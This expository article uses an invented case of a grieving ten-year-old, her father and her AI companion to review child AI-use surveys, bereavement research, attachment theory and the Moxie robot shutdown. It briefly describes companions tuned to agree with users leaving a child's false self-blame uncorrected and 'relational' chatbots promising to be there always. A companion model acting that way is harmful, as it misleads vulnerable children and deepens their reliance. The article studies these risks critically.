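# How AI companions should weigh a grieving child's wishes against guardians' authority

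## The conflict between a grieving child, a guardian and an AI companion

AI companions are conversational AI systems that can sustain a social relationship with a user. Many children now talk to them, including some who have lost a parent. A bereaved child may want one thing from the companion while her guardian wants another, and the companion then has to decide whose instructions to follow.

The following invented case, which later sections return to, shows how such a conflict can build up. Nadia is ten. Her mother died four months ago, and her father is now her only guardian. Nadia talks to an AI companion every night. She has told it many stories about her mother, such as the day they drove two hours in the wrong direction looking for the sea, and the companion brings these stories up on later nights. When her father finds out, he first tells the companion to stop discussing Nadia's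 mother, later to tell him what Nadia says, and finally to delete itself. Nadia asks it to carry on and to keep her secrets, and later asks it to speak as her mother.

Both of them may be reasonable. The father may have noticed that his daughter now confides in the companion instead of him, or he may be unable to bear hearing those stories through a bedroom door. The companion usually could not know which.

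### What an AI companion is

In the narrow sense, an "AI companion" is a type of product. *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025) describes a chatbot designed for personal conversation and gives Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as common examples. *Talking to machines*, from the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, distinguishes companions, which companies present as sources of friendship and emotional support, from assistants, which they present as tools for tasks, information and learning. The regulator adds that the boundary is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction.

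That blurring is a reason to use the term "AI companion" broadly, for any conversational AI system that can sustain a social relationship with its user, whether or not a company sells it for that purpose. A tutoring AI is a conversational AI system that a company or school offers to help a child learn, and it can also be a companion. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) points out in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that a general chatbot can become a companion in private, and that a tool made for teenagers can drift towards intimacy if its default settings reward frequent use, agreement and attachment. For that reason, she examines how models behave rather than product types.

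The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege this kind of drift in their lawsuit over ChatGPT. Sanford reports that, by their account, he first used it for homework and came to treat it as a confidant, although OpenAI markets it as an assistant. Nadia's companion could also have started as a maths tutor. Her father's conflict with it would be much the same, except that a school might also have a say.

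Such a system feels like one continuing partner mainly because it has persistent memory and a fixed persona. A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, and it produces each reply from whatever text the surrounding software gives it. To provide persistent memory, the software typically saves transcripts or short notes from earlier conversations (say, that Nadia's mother once got lost on the way to the sea), selects the ones relevant to what the child has just typed, and adds them to the model's input before the model replies. The persona is a description of a name, a manner of speaking and perhaps a life history, which the software supplies in every conversation. In Children and Screens' webinar *AI Companions and Kids* (2025), Michael Robb, head of research at the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that companions can remember conversations, adapt to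 individual personalities and present something that seems like empathy.

None of this requires the companion to be a single lasting thing. The company could replace the underlying model, and Nadia would still find the same name and stories, perhaps in a slightly different voice. The continuity comes mostly from a file of notes and a page of instructions, both of which the company can edit.

The father and daughter are asking for changes to different parts of the system. A ban on discussing the mother would add a line to the instructions. It would leave the stored stories intact, and the father could lift it later. Reporting to him would change who can read the conversations but need not change the conversations themselves, and Nadia's request for secrecy concerns the same records. "Delete yourself" is the vaguest of his instructions. The model would continue serving other users, so the father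 can remove only Nadia's account, the persona she knows and the notes. Once the company erases the notes, they may be impossible to restore. Nadia's last request would replace the persona with an imitation of her mother based on the stories, making the companion a griefbot, an AI system that imitates a particular dead person. A company could grant some of these requests and refuse others, for instance by pausing the nightly talks but keeping the stories.

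### Who gives the instructions, and four questions to keep apart

Besides Nadia and her father, a developer and an operator also instruct the companion. The developer trained the underlying model and built general limits into it. The operator, the company or school that offers the system to users, wrote the persona and decided what the memory stores. It also decides which parental controls exist, meaning the settings that let a guardian (a parent or other person with legal responsibility for a child) limit, shape or observe the child's use. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The developer and operator give most of their instructions before Nadia opens the app, and in some cases they have already ranked whose instructions take priority.

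The companion may also be unable to tell who is speaking. If the father types his order into Nadia's chat window, the companion has only the words to go on, and a ten-year-old can type "this is her dad" as easily as he can. If he gives the order through a separate guardian account, the companion has better evidence that it came from him. Nadia's case is simpler because she has a single guardian. Two parents who disagreed would add another conflict.

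This case raises four separate questions: what Nadia wants, what is good for her, who may decide, and what the companion should do. It is easy to mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

What the child wants is a question of fact, but the answer isn't always simple. She may want the talks to continue and want her father to know about them, but have no idea how to tell him. Her request to hear her mother's voice may reflect a settled wish or the distress of one bad night.

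What is good for a grieving ten-year-old depends on how children grieve and how AI companions affect them over time. She can want something that harms her, and even a loving father can forbid something that would help. At least in principle, evidence can tell us much about what is good for her.

Evidence that the talks help Nadia has much less bearing on who should have authority. Guardians make many choices for children that someone else could have made better, and in most cases people do not think this means someone else should decide. If a researcher found such evidence, it would be a reason for her father to change his mind, but not yet a reason for commercial software to overrule him.

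His authority also does not settle what the companion should do. Even if he is entitled to have the account deleted, his instruction to delete it does not determine whether the companion should tell Nadia beforehand or disappear without warning. She might also say things that the companion should pass on to him at once, even if he is not entitled to a transcript of everything she says. The companion has to act before the other questions are settled, because Nadia will type something tonight, and any reply, including a refusal to talk, puts one person's instruction ahead of another's.

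### How many children use these systems

The survey figures vary widely, mostly because researchers asked different things. The usual baseline is the 2025 survey behind Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. The organisation described companions to teenagers as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal or meaningful, and told them to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants. In its latest census, summarised in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), it asked about chatbots and companions together, and only about use in free time, whereas the Australian regulator asked about them separately.

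Questions about emotional support differ just as much. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers children who discuss their feelings or personal problems with AI. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center asked about emotional support or advice. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), from the US suicide-prevention charity The Jed Foundation, gives a figure for students who use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

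| Survey | Date | Respondents | Measure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, companions | April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| eSafety | February–March 2026 | 1,950 Australian children, 10–17 | Used an AI companion | 8% |
| Common Sense Media, all media | Published October 2026 | 1,211 US children, 9–17 | Ever used a chatbot or companion in free time | 65% |
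| Common Sense Media, AI use | March 2026 | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | AI users who have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Pew, in Silberling | Published February 2026 | US teenagers | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation | October 2025–April 2026 | Over 5,500 US middle and high school students | Use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

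None of the 2026 surveys directly updates the 72% figure. The closest US figure is that 77% of teenagers have used a chatbot or companion in their free time, but this includes anyone who once asked ChatGPT for football scores. The Australian figure of 8% almost certainly doesn't reflect a collapse in use. In the same survey, 78% of children had used an AI assistant, and children who tell an assistant about their day probably counted it as an assistant rather than a companion. Under the broad definition of a companion, 8% is too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

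For a child of Nadia's age, the October census is more informative. It puts use at 36% among nine-year-olds, 55% among eleven-year-olds and 73% among thirteen-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Records taken directly from phones give lower numbers. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told the Children and Screens webinar that a parental monitoring app showed about half of children over 13 using generative AI apps, compared with about 20% of preteens and about 10% of eight- and nine-year-olds. Use on other devices may explain some of the gap. Common Sense Media found that among AI users aged 9 to 12, 47% use AI on a school computer or tablet and 37% on a shared family device, and a monitor on the child's own phone would miss both. In the same survey, 38% of all children, and 31% of those aged 9 to 12, had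 used AI learning tools such as Khanmigo.

The 37% figure for emotional support is a share of children who use AI, equal to roughly 32% of all children aged 9 to 17. For ages 9 to 12, it is 29% of AI users, or a little under a quarter of all children that age. Most children who seek emotional support from AI do so rarely. Only 5% of AI users of any age discuss their feelings with AI every day, so Nadia's nightly talks are unusual. When asked whom they would go to first with feelings or personal problems, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

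Pew's 12% matches the 2025 companion survey, in which 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. The Jed Foundation's much higher figure comes from a looser question, which would seem to cover a 15-year-old in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after a chemistry test. The foundation's students also came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so they are not a national sample. The foundation found worse mental health among students who turn to AI in distress, but its research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress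 or distressed students seek out AI.

No published survey appears to count bereaved children separately. Common Sense Media breaks its results down by age, gender, race, household income, loneliness and difficulty making friends. The closest category for Nadia is "vulnerable" children, which Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, uses in its reports. The Decoder reports that these children are nearly three times as likely as their peers to use companion products, and that 23% of them say they use chatbots because they have no one else to talk to. But according to Neugnot-Cerioli, the category covers children with special educational needs or a health condition that needs professional help, so it excludes a child who is otherwise well but whose mother died four months ago.

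Adding a question about bereavement to the existing surveys would not help much, because a sample of about 1,200 children probably includes only a handful who have recently lost a parent. Lonely children might serve as a rough stand-in, though we don't know whether a grieving ten-year-old behaves like a lonely one. Among AI users, 45% of those who feel lonely at least sometimes have discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the rest.

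## How children grieve and what helps them

Surveys of AI use contain little about bereaved children, but grief researchers have studied them for decades, and one team stayed in contact with the families in its trial for 15 years. Nearly all of this research predates AI companions, but it still helps in judging what is good for Nadia. It also helps in understanding what she wants, because the same request can mean different things depending on what a child understands about death.

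### What children understand about death

Psychologists treat the concept of death as several ideas that a child can grasp at different times. *A New Instrument to Assess Children's Understanding of Death* describes four core ones: all living things die (universality), the dead cannot come back to life (irreversibility), a dead body no longer breathes, feels or thinks (non-functionality), and death has causes, such as organ failure (causality). *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* uses a more detailed list of seven, including the ideas that one will die oneself and that nobody can know exactly when.

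Most children have heard the word "death" by the age of three, according to *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, but they take longer to understand it. Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded in a 1984 review that most children in modern urban societies come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent, that the body stops working, and that every living thing dies. Understanding what causes death tends to come later, since it takes some knowledge of how bodies work. These ages are averages, and a child who has already lost someone, or whose family talks openly about death, may understand much earlier.

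Older children can understand death biologically and still believe that something of the person carries on. In interviews published in 2005, Paul Harris and Marta Giménez described a grandparent's death to Spanish children aged 7 and 11, once in a medical setting and once in a religious one. Many said that the body had stopped working and also that something of the person carried on. The 11-year-olds were more likely than the 7-year-olds to say that something carried on.

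No published study appears to have asked bereaved children what they think of AI companions, so we can only reason from what they understand about death. If a companion knows her family's stories, a four-year-old who thinks death is reversible might conclude that her dead mother is somewhere else and can be reached. If an adult deleted the companion and then restored it, she would also have seen something "die" and come back. A child who thinks the dead can still hear might ask the companion to pass on a message, and promising to do so would be a terrible answer. Some young children also believe that their own bad behaviour caused the death. A companion could correct this belief, but one trained to agree with users might leave it uncorrected.

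At ten, Nadia almost certainly knows that her mother cannot come back. She probably asks to hear her mother's voice out of longing rather than confusion, and explaining that death is final would not address that longing. A five-year-old making the same request would need to hear plainly that the companion is a computer program and cannot reach her mother. The family may have religious beliefs about whether anything of a person survives death, and the companion should not contradict them.

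### Ordinary grief and the conditions it resembles

Ordinary grief in a child includes sadness, yearning, anger and worry about who will look after her. It comes and goes, so a ten-year-old can cry at bedtime and argue about football boots at breakfast. Boelen and Spuij (2024) note in *Individual and systemic variables associated with prolonged grief and other emotional distress* that most bereaved children have no lasting psychological problems.

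In prolonged grief, the distress stays intense and disabling. *Acute and long-term grief reactions and experiences in parentally cancer-bereaved teenagers* lists symptoms including pain at the separation, preoccupation with the dead person, and difficulty accepting the loss or returning to normal life. According to the paper, researchers still dispute how well the category fits children. The main diagnostic manuals require at least six months of symptoms in a child. Nadia's mother died four months ago, so a clinician could not yet diagnose her with it, however bad her nights are.

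Depression is less specific to the loss. A depressed child feels low or loses interest in most things, including those unrelated to her mother. Post-traumatic stress centres on the frightening event, which the child relives and tries to avoid. Spuij, Reitz and colleagues (2012), in *Distinctiveness of symptoms of prolonged grief, depression, and post-traumatic stress*, tested whether the three are different conditions in 197 bereaved children aged 8 to 12 and 135 bereaved teenagers. In both groups, a statistical model with three separate but correlated sets of symptoms fitted the answers better than a model with one general kind of distress.

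The overlap makes it hard to judge a child from her words. A child with any of these conditions, or none, could say "I think about Mum all the time." It helps to know whether the thoughts are welcome. Researchers who measure troubled grief ask about unwanted, intrusive thoughts of the death, but Nadia's nightly stories about getting lost on the way to the sea sound like memories she chooses.

### How many bereaved children develop problems

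In the Harvard Child Bereavement Study, William Worden and Phyllis Silverman followed 125 children aged 6 to 17 who had lost a parent and compared them with children who had not. One year after the death, 19% of the bereaved children and 10% of the comparison group had serious emotional or behavioural problems. After two years, the figures were 21% and 6%. About four in five bereaved children were doing reasonably well at each point, but the gap between the groups had widened by the second year, when adults may have stopped watching for problems.

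A University of Pittsburgh team that included Nadine Melhem and David Brent followed 216 young people who had lost a parent to suicide, an accident or sudden illness, and 172 who had not, for up to seven years. *The Burden of Bereavement* (2018) reports that at the first interview, nine months after the death, 17.6% of the bereaved group had depression, compared with 4.1% of the others. Post-traumatic stress disorder affected 8.3% of the bereaved group and none of the others.

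Some of that gap existed before the parents died. The bereaved children already had more psychiatric problems and had suffered more abuse, and their parents had more psychiatric disorders. After the researchers adjusted for this, bereavement still multiplied the rate of new depression by about 2.7. The extra risk was mainly among children who were 12 or younger when the parent died. Their rate was almost five times that of the comparison group, with a plausible range of about two to twelve times. Teenagers showed no clear increase. A child of Nadia's age is therefore in the higher-risk group, at least if her mother died suddenly. The team found no significant effect on anxiety disorders, and the increase in suicidal thoughts was no longer significant after the adjustment.

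Melhem's team also tracked the children's grief over 33 months. According to the summary in *Domain-specific and multidomain resilience among parentally bereaved youth* (Sandler, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 58.8% had low grief that fell, 30.8% had moderate grief that also fell, and 10.4% had high grief that stayed high. The last group is the one for which prolonged grief is a real concern.

In their own sample of 244 bereaved children, Sandler and colleagues found that how well children seemed to be coping depended on what was measured and who was asked. Over 14 months, 83% had consistently low depression scores, but only 36% consistently had few unwanted thoughts about the death. The researchers classed 45% of the children as doing well emotionally when the child's and the caregiver's answers had to agree, and 96% when a good result from either was enough. Nadia's father may be sincere but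 wrong about whether she is fine. The companion is no better placed to judge, since it has only what she types at night.

### Keeping a bond with the dead parent

Nadia's father might think that all these stories are stopping her from moving on. Grief theorists once held a similar view, that mourners pass through stages until they detach themselves from the dead person. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* describes how Dennis Klass and colleagues challenged this view. In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Klass, Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that many bereaved people keep an inner relationship with the person who died and that this need not be a sign of illness.

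According to *Still With Me?*, such a bond can include remembering and dreaming of the person, telling stories, looking at photographs, keeping possessions and sometimes speaking to the dead directly. The Harvard researchers had found that four months after the death, more than half of the children in their study still talked to the dead parent, and most felt that the parent was watching them. By that standard, Nadia's behaviour is ordinary except that it involves software.

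Researchers have not settled when bonds with the dead help. *Bereaved Families*, a study of parents who had lost a child, suggests that researchers disagree partly because they group two kinds of bond together. External bonds depend on something physical, such as an object that stands in for the person, and the study associates them with early grief and difficulty accepting the absence. Internalised bonds include shared anecdotes, lessons to live by and a sense of support at important moments, and the study describes these as healthier. The distinction is useful, but the evidence comes mostly from adults. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a mourner who is struggling may cling harder to objects.

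Telling the story of the drive to the sea looks like an internalised bond. A griefbot speaking in her mother's voice would be closer to an external one, since Nadia would depend on the software to keep the voice going. The companion's saved notes are harder to classify because they are external but work much like a box of letters, which few people would tell a grieving child to burn. A father who wants less AI in his daughter's life could ask for a copy of the stories before deleting anything and tell them with her himself.

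### The Family Bereavement Program

The best evidence on what helps over the long term comes from the Family Bereavement Program. Researchers at Arizona State University developed it and, between 1996 and 1999, recruited 156 families with 244 children aged 8 to 16 who had lost a parent 3 to 30 months earlier. They randomly assigned 90 families (135 children) to the programme and 66 families (109 children) to a control group that received books about grief.

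The programme had 12 group sessions. Caregivers and children mostly met separately but did some practice together. The caregivers learned to look after themselves, listen actively and shield their children from stressful events, as Psychiatric News' *Family Bereavement Program Offers Long-Term Protection Against Depression* (2023) describes. The children practised coping and handling strong emotions. The researchers referred some families for treatment instead of enrolling them, including those in which someone was suicidal or the caregiver had major depression, so the results may not apply to families with the most severe problems.

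The early results were mixed. By the end of the programme, parenting, the children's coping and the caregivers' mental health had improved more than in the control group. Eleven months later, however, the programme had reduced emotional and behavioural problems only in girls and in children who had started with more of them.

In *Six-year follow-up of a preventive intervention for parentally bereaved youths*, Sandler, Ayers and colleagues found broader benefits than at 11 months. Children in the programme group had better self-esteem and fewer behavioural problems, and their surviving parents had less depression. But diagnosed mental disorders were less common only among children who had started the programme with fewer problems, almost the reverse of the pattern at 11 months. Subgroup results that change this much between follow-ups are a poor basis for predicting which child will benefit.

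| Outcome | Follow-up | Programme | Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural problems, teachers' ratings (lower is better) | 6 years | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Children's self-esteem (higher is better) | 6 years | 33.9 | 31.9 |
| Surviving parents' depression score (lower is better) | 6 years | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Major depression | 15 years | 13.5% | 28.1% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 15 years | 4.8% | 12.2% |

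The effects on grief were smaller. Unwanted thoughts about the death fell further in the programme group by the end of the sessions and were still lower after six years, but a second scale, measuring present feelings of grief, showed no such benefit. *When a parent dies*, a systematic review of support for bereaved families, reports effects of no more than 0.27 standard deviations on either scale at any follow-up, compared with about 0.4 for self-esteem and parental depression at six years.

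The most striking result is for depression at 15 years, when the children had become adults. *Developmental Pathways of the Family Bereavement Program to Prevent Major Depression* (Sandler, Tein and colleagues, 2023) reports an odds ratio of 0.332, meaning that the odds of major depression in the programme group were about a third of those in the control group. Psychiatric News reported this as "67% less likely", which confuses odds with probability. ASU News' *Family bereavement program shown to reduce long-term depression in children* (2023) correctly reports that the rate was roughly half that of the control group.

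With 186 people still in the trial, the percentages correspond to only 14 cases among 104 people in the programme group and 23 among 82 in the control group. Four more cases in the programme group would have made a simple comparison statistically non-significant. Healio's *Family bereavement program for kids linked to less depression 15 years later* (2023) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.84 for the odds ratio, which is compatible with anything from a fairly modest benefit to a very large one. It describes the effect on anxiety as only marginal.

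Dropout is a lesser worry. The team still had data on 89% of the children after six years, and Sandler, Tein and colleagues (2015) found in *Cascading Pathways to the Long-Term Effects of the Family Bereavement Program* that dropout rates did not differ between the two groups. Between 20% and 24% had dropped out by 15 years, depending on how dropout is counted.

The programme also seems to have reduced suicidal thoughts and attempts. In *The Effects of the Family Bereavement Program to Reduce Suicide Ideation* (2016), Sandler, Tein and colleagues estimated that it prevented them in roughly 10% of the children who took part. The effect was significant at both 6 and 15 years according to their abstract, but marginal at 6 years according to a University of Minnesota summary of the same paper. The measure combined thoughts with attempts, which are far more serious. UConn Today's *UConn Study*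 also describes the reduction as unanticipated. This calls for some caution, because a team that measures many outcomes over 15 years will probably find a few differences by chance.

### The part that parenting played

The researchers' analyses suggest that a few months of group sessions still mattered 15 years later partly because they improved the surviving caregiver's "positive parenting", meaning warmth, time to talk, praise and consistent rules. In *Reducing suicide risk in parentally bereaved youth through promoting effective parenting*, Zhang, Sandler and colleagues (2021) found that children whose caregivers' parenting improved during the programme thought better of themselves and felt closer to their caregivers six years later. Each of these was associated with a lower risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts.

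The programme reduced depression in a similar way, but also by improving the children's own skills. *Developmental pathways for the prevention of depression in parentally-bereaved youth* (2023), a press release about the 15-year findings, attributes part of this effect to better parenting, better coping, fewer unwanted thoughts about the death and less need to hide feelings. These changes led to fewer emotional problems and less negative views of the self at six years, and then to less depression.

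This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers could randomly assign families to the programme but not to better parenting. A parent who improved a lot may also have had more money, more help from relatives or an easier child. And because every family in the programme received both caregiver and children's sessions, we cannot tell from the trial whether helping Nadia's father alone would have worked.

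### Other trials and reviews

Most programmes for bereaved children have had less impressive results. In 2007 Joseph Currier, Jason Holland and Robert Neimeyer pooled 13 controlled studies and found no significant overall benefit. This conflicts with the Arizona trial less than it seems to, because the meta-analysis appeared before the trial's 6-year and 15-year results, and the Arizona programme's effects at 11 months had been patchy. Most bereaved children also recover without help, so a programme open to all of them has little to improve in the first year. Currier and colleagues saw better results in studies that selected children who were already struggling or reached them sooner after the death.

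Later reviews are somewhat more favourable. Rita Rosner and colleagues pooled 15 controlled studies in 2010 and found a small to moderate benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. *The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions*, a 2025 review of reviews that also covers adults, discusses 24 reviews with positive but qualified conclusions. Four of those 24 stress weak or mixed effects.

A Dutch team developed Grief-Help to treat children who already have prolonged grief. It combines nine sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for the child with five counselling sessions for the parents (Spuij, Prinzie and colleagues, 2013, *The effectiveness of Grief-Help, a cognitive behavioural treatment for prolonged grief*). Trial results published in 2021 showed that it reduced prolonged grief more than supportive counselling did.

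### From the trials to Nadia's father

The Arizona trial is a good reason to support the surviving caregiver as well as the child. Nadia's father is grieving too, and his warmth and attention may affect how she is doing years from now. A companion would serve the same aim as the programme if it helped her tell him about the stories, or if it helped him, for instance by suggesting how to start a conversation about her mother. Sandler's team has been testing an online version of the caregiver sessions, but online lessons for a parent are very different from an AI companion for a child.

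The Arizona researchers included serious arguments with the surviving parent in their list of stressful events after a death. A shouting match over the companion could hurt Nadia even if her father is right, and a companion that encouraged her to defy him could hurt her too.

This evidence doesn't show whether the nightly talks are good for her. Perhaps they give her practice in saying what she feels, much like one of the skills the programme taught. They could also lead her to hide those feelings from her father. The trial compared groups run by trained leaders against books, and more than half of the caregivers in the control group reported reading less than half of theirs. It had no group of children with a talking partner available every night. To test the effect of such a partner, researchers would have to randomly assign bereaved families to have a companion or not, then measure the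 child's grief and how much she still talks to her parent. Ideally they would follow the families for years, since the Arizona team would have missed its largest effect if it had stopped at 11 months.

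## A child's attachment to an AI companion, and what happens when it ends

If Nadia's father removes the companion, what she loses depends partly on the kind of tie she has to it. People often say that children become attached to chatbots, meaning only that they are fond of them, but psychologists use the word more narrowly. The difference matters for Nadia because the person she lost four months ago was almost certainly an attachment figure in the psychologists' sense.

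### What counts as attachment

John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, thought that children have a built-in system for staying near someone who protects them. A child keeps track of whether that person is within reach. When she is frightened, ill or tired, she looks for them, and once she finds them she calms down and goes back to playing.

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, later distinguished attachment from other close bonds. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) lists her criteria. All close bonds, including attachments, last, matter emotionally and tie the person to a particular figure whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to stay close to that figure, and unwanted separation causes distress. The bond is an attachment only if the person also turns to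 the figure for comfort and security (a safe haven) and explores more confidently because the figure is available (a secure base). A child can therefore love a friend without being attached in this sense.

Weaker ties can look like attachment from the outside. A child may adore a television character, but the character can't answer her, whereas the companion replies and brings up stories she has told it. A blanket can calm her at night, and an identical new one often won't do, but it doesn't ask about her day. She may also simply have a habit, and if she only misses having something to do at nine o'clock, she would probably settle for a different app or a book.

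### Whether a tie to a companion qualifies

Researchers disagree about whether users become attached to AI companions. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users show all four marks of attachment. They seek closeness to the companion, are distressed by separation from it, turn to it for comfort (a "safe haven") and draw confidence from it to explore (a "secure base"). In one study he cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. He concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. Most of his evidence comes from adults who had chosen a companion product, so it supports few conclusions about children.

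Khan and Blagrove use a stricter test for attachment. They ask whether the tie is lasting and meaningful, whether the person prefers this agent to a matched alternative, whether the agent's presence changes the body's response to stress, and whether the person seeks it out under threat or explores more because it is there. They applied these questions to a sample of published studies, mostly of robots, and found that none had established an attachment.

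In the study that came closest, Nozawa and colleagues placed a robot in families' homes for a week and then observed the children during a separation from their mothers. The children touched the robot more while their mothers were away, which looks like seeking a safe haven. But the researchers didn't offer a second, identical robot, so we can't tell whether the children wanted that particular robot or would have touched any robot nearby.

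With software, it is hard even to say what "that robot" means. Khan and Blagrove suggest copying a person's history with one agent into another and seeing whether the person still prefers the original. Nadia's companion is little more than a persona and saved notes, so there is hardly an original to prefer. Her bond seems to be with the character and the shared stories, since those are what she would miss, even if a strict reader would say that she has no bond with a particular agent.

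From what we know, Nadia's tie to the companion has some features of attachment. She talks to it every night and asks it to continue when her father objects. She probably goes to it for comfort, since a grieving child is tired and alone at bedtime. Nothing yet suggests that it serves as a secure base. One sign would be if the talks made her more willing to sleep at a friend's house or mention her mother at breakfast.

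*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examines Reddit posts by teenagers about depending on chatbots. Some of the teenagers found a chatbot more reliable than the people in their lives, and some wanted it to fill an absence. The paper also compares such bonds to pretend play. That comparison shouldn't reassure a parent too much, because a child can know that a game is pretend and still cry when it stops.

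### Whether children think it has feelings

Children's beliefs about a companion affect what losing it would mean to them. In an experiment published in 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 play with a humanoid robot for 15 minutes. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most children said the robot had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. The 15-year-olds held these beliefs less strongly than the younger children. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so it was more convincing than most robots of its time, but a child today can have a far better conversation with a chatbot on a phone.

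Children attribute feelings to robots by the age of five, according to evidence cited in *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), a study of children aged 6 to 11. Older children often hold two views at once. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies, calls this "dual consciousness" and also found that children's social and moral responses to chatbots were inconsistent. Nadia may be able to explain that the companion is a computer program and still worry that it will be lonely without her.

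A parent's presence may help. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), young children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent and with both together. Those who believed that the chatbot could see or hear had more activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other minds when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. The authors suggest that a parent can explain odd replies and what the system can't do. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what a child believes, but the advice is sensible. It is relevant to Nadia because she has been having these conversations alone.

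### How a companion's way of talking affects closeness

Companies can make a chatbot feel closer or more distant by changing how it talks. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested this with 284 pairs of US parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each person read two short conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose group had ignored her ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot said that it cared, was proud of her and would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it was kind but said that AI has no feelings, and it talked about what many students experience. The two versions were almost the same length and gave similar advice.

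Among adolescents who stated a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the plain one. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, with 53% preferring the relational chatbot and 29% the plain one.

| Adolescents' average rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
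| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Adolescents may well have found the plain chatbot less helpful than the other one. Kim and colleagues conclude that they found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. The effect on closeness is much clearer.

The adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, by their parents' account, than those who preferred the plain one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. The differences in family relationships and anxiety were moderate, each about half a standard deviation or a little more. Parents' reports of depression showed no clear difference. We can't tell from the study whether unhappy children seek out warm chatbots or warm chatbots make children unhappier, and reading two short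 conversations is very different from months of nightly talks. Still, the findings give some reason to expect that a lonely or anxious bereaved child would prefer the relational style.

The promise always to be there is the worst part of that style for such a child, because the company can't guarantee it and Nadia's father can end the arrangement at any time. A companion could be warm about her stories without making that promise.

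### Huntington's argument from family law

Clare Huntington, a family law professor at Columbia, thinks lawmakers should treat these relationships as real to the user even though the companion isn't a person. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington '96 on AI Companions*, she argues that attachment does people a lot of good but also makes them vulnerable, above all when one side has more power. Family law is meant to encourage attachment and prevent its abuse, and it sometimes sets rules before any harm has occurred. Huntington wants lawmakers to do the same for AI companions, especially those that minors use.

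She created a companion called Edith, texted with it for about 35 minutes on the subway after something at work had annoyed her, and felt better. But she says a user is really in a relationship with a technology company, and most of these companies are trying to make money.

Huntington uses "attachment" more loosely than Ainsworth did, but her argument still holds under the stricter definition, because a child who relies on a companion for comfort is vulnerable whether or not the companion is also a secure base. The argument implies that the company has duties towards Nadia, including a duty not to exploit her reliance. It doesn't show that her father must keep the companion, since a parent may also remove something because his child has come to depend on it.

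### When companies ended the relationship

Moxie was a small blue robot with large green eyes and the voice of a boy about eight years old. Its maker, Embodied, sold it as a companion that would help children with skills such as taking turns and managing emotions. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing and that the robots, which relied on its servers, would stop working. Parents posted videos of their children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

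Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown. It also offered OpenMoxie, which let families keep some functions by running the software themselves. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, call this damage control, because the notice was short and few families had the programming skills to use OpenMoxie.

Yang and colleagues then showed four of the videos to 72 US adults and asked who was responsible for the children's distress. The participants blamed the company most often, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. The researchers used these answers to draw up a scheme of shared responsibility. Companies would plan for their own failure, perhaps with insurance or money set aside, and developers would build robots whose basic functions work offline. Marketers would stop implying that the robot is a permanent friend. Parents would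 set limits and explain what the robot is, and governments would enforce minimum standards.

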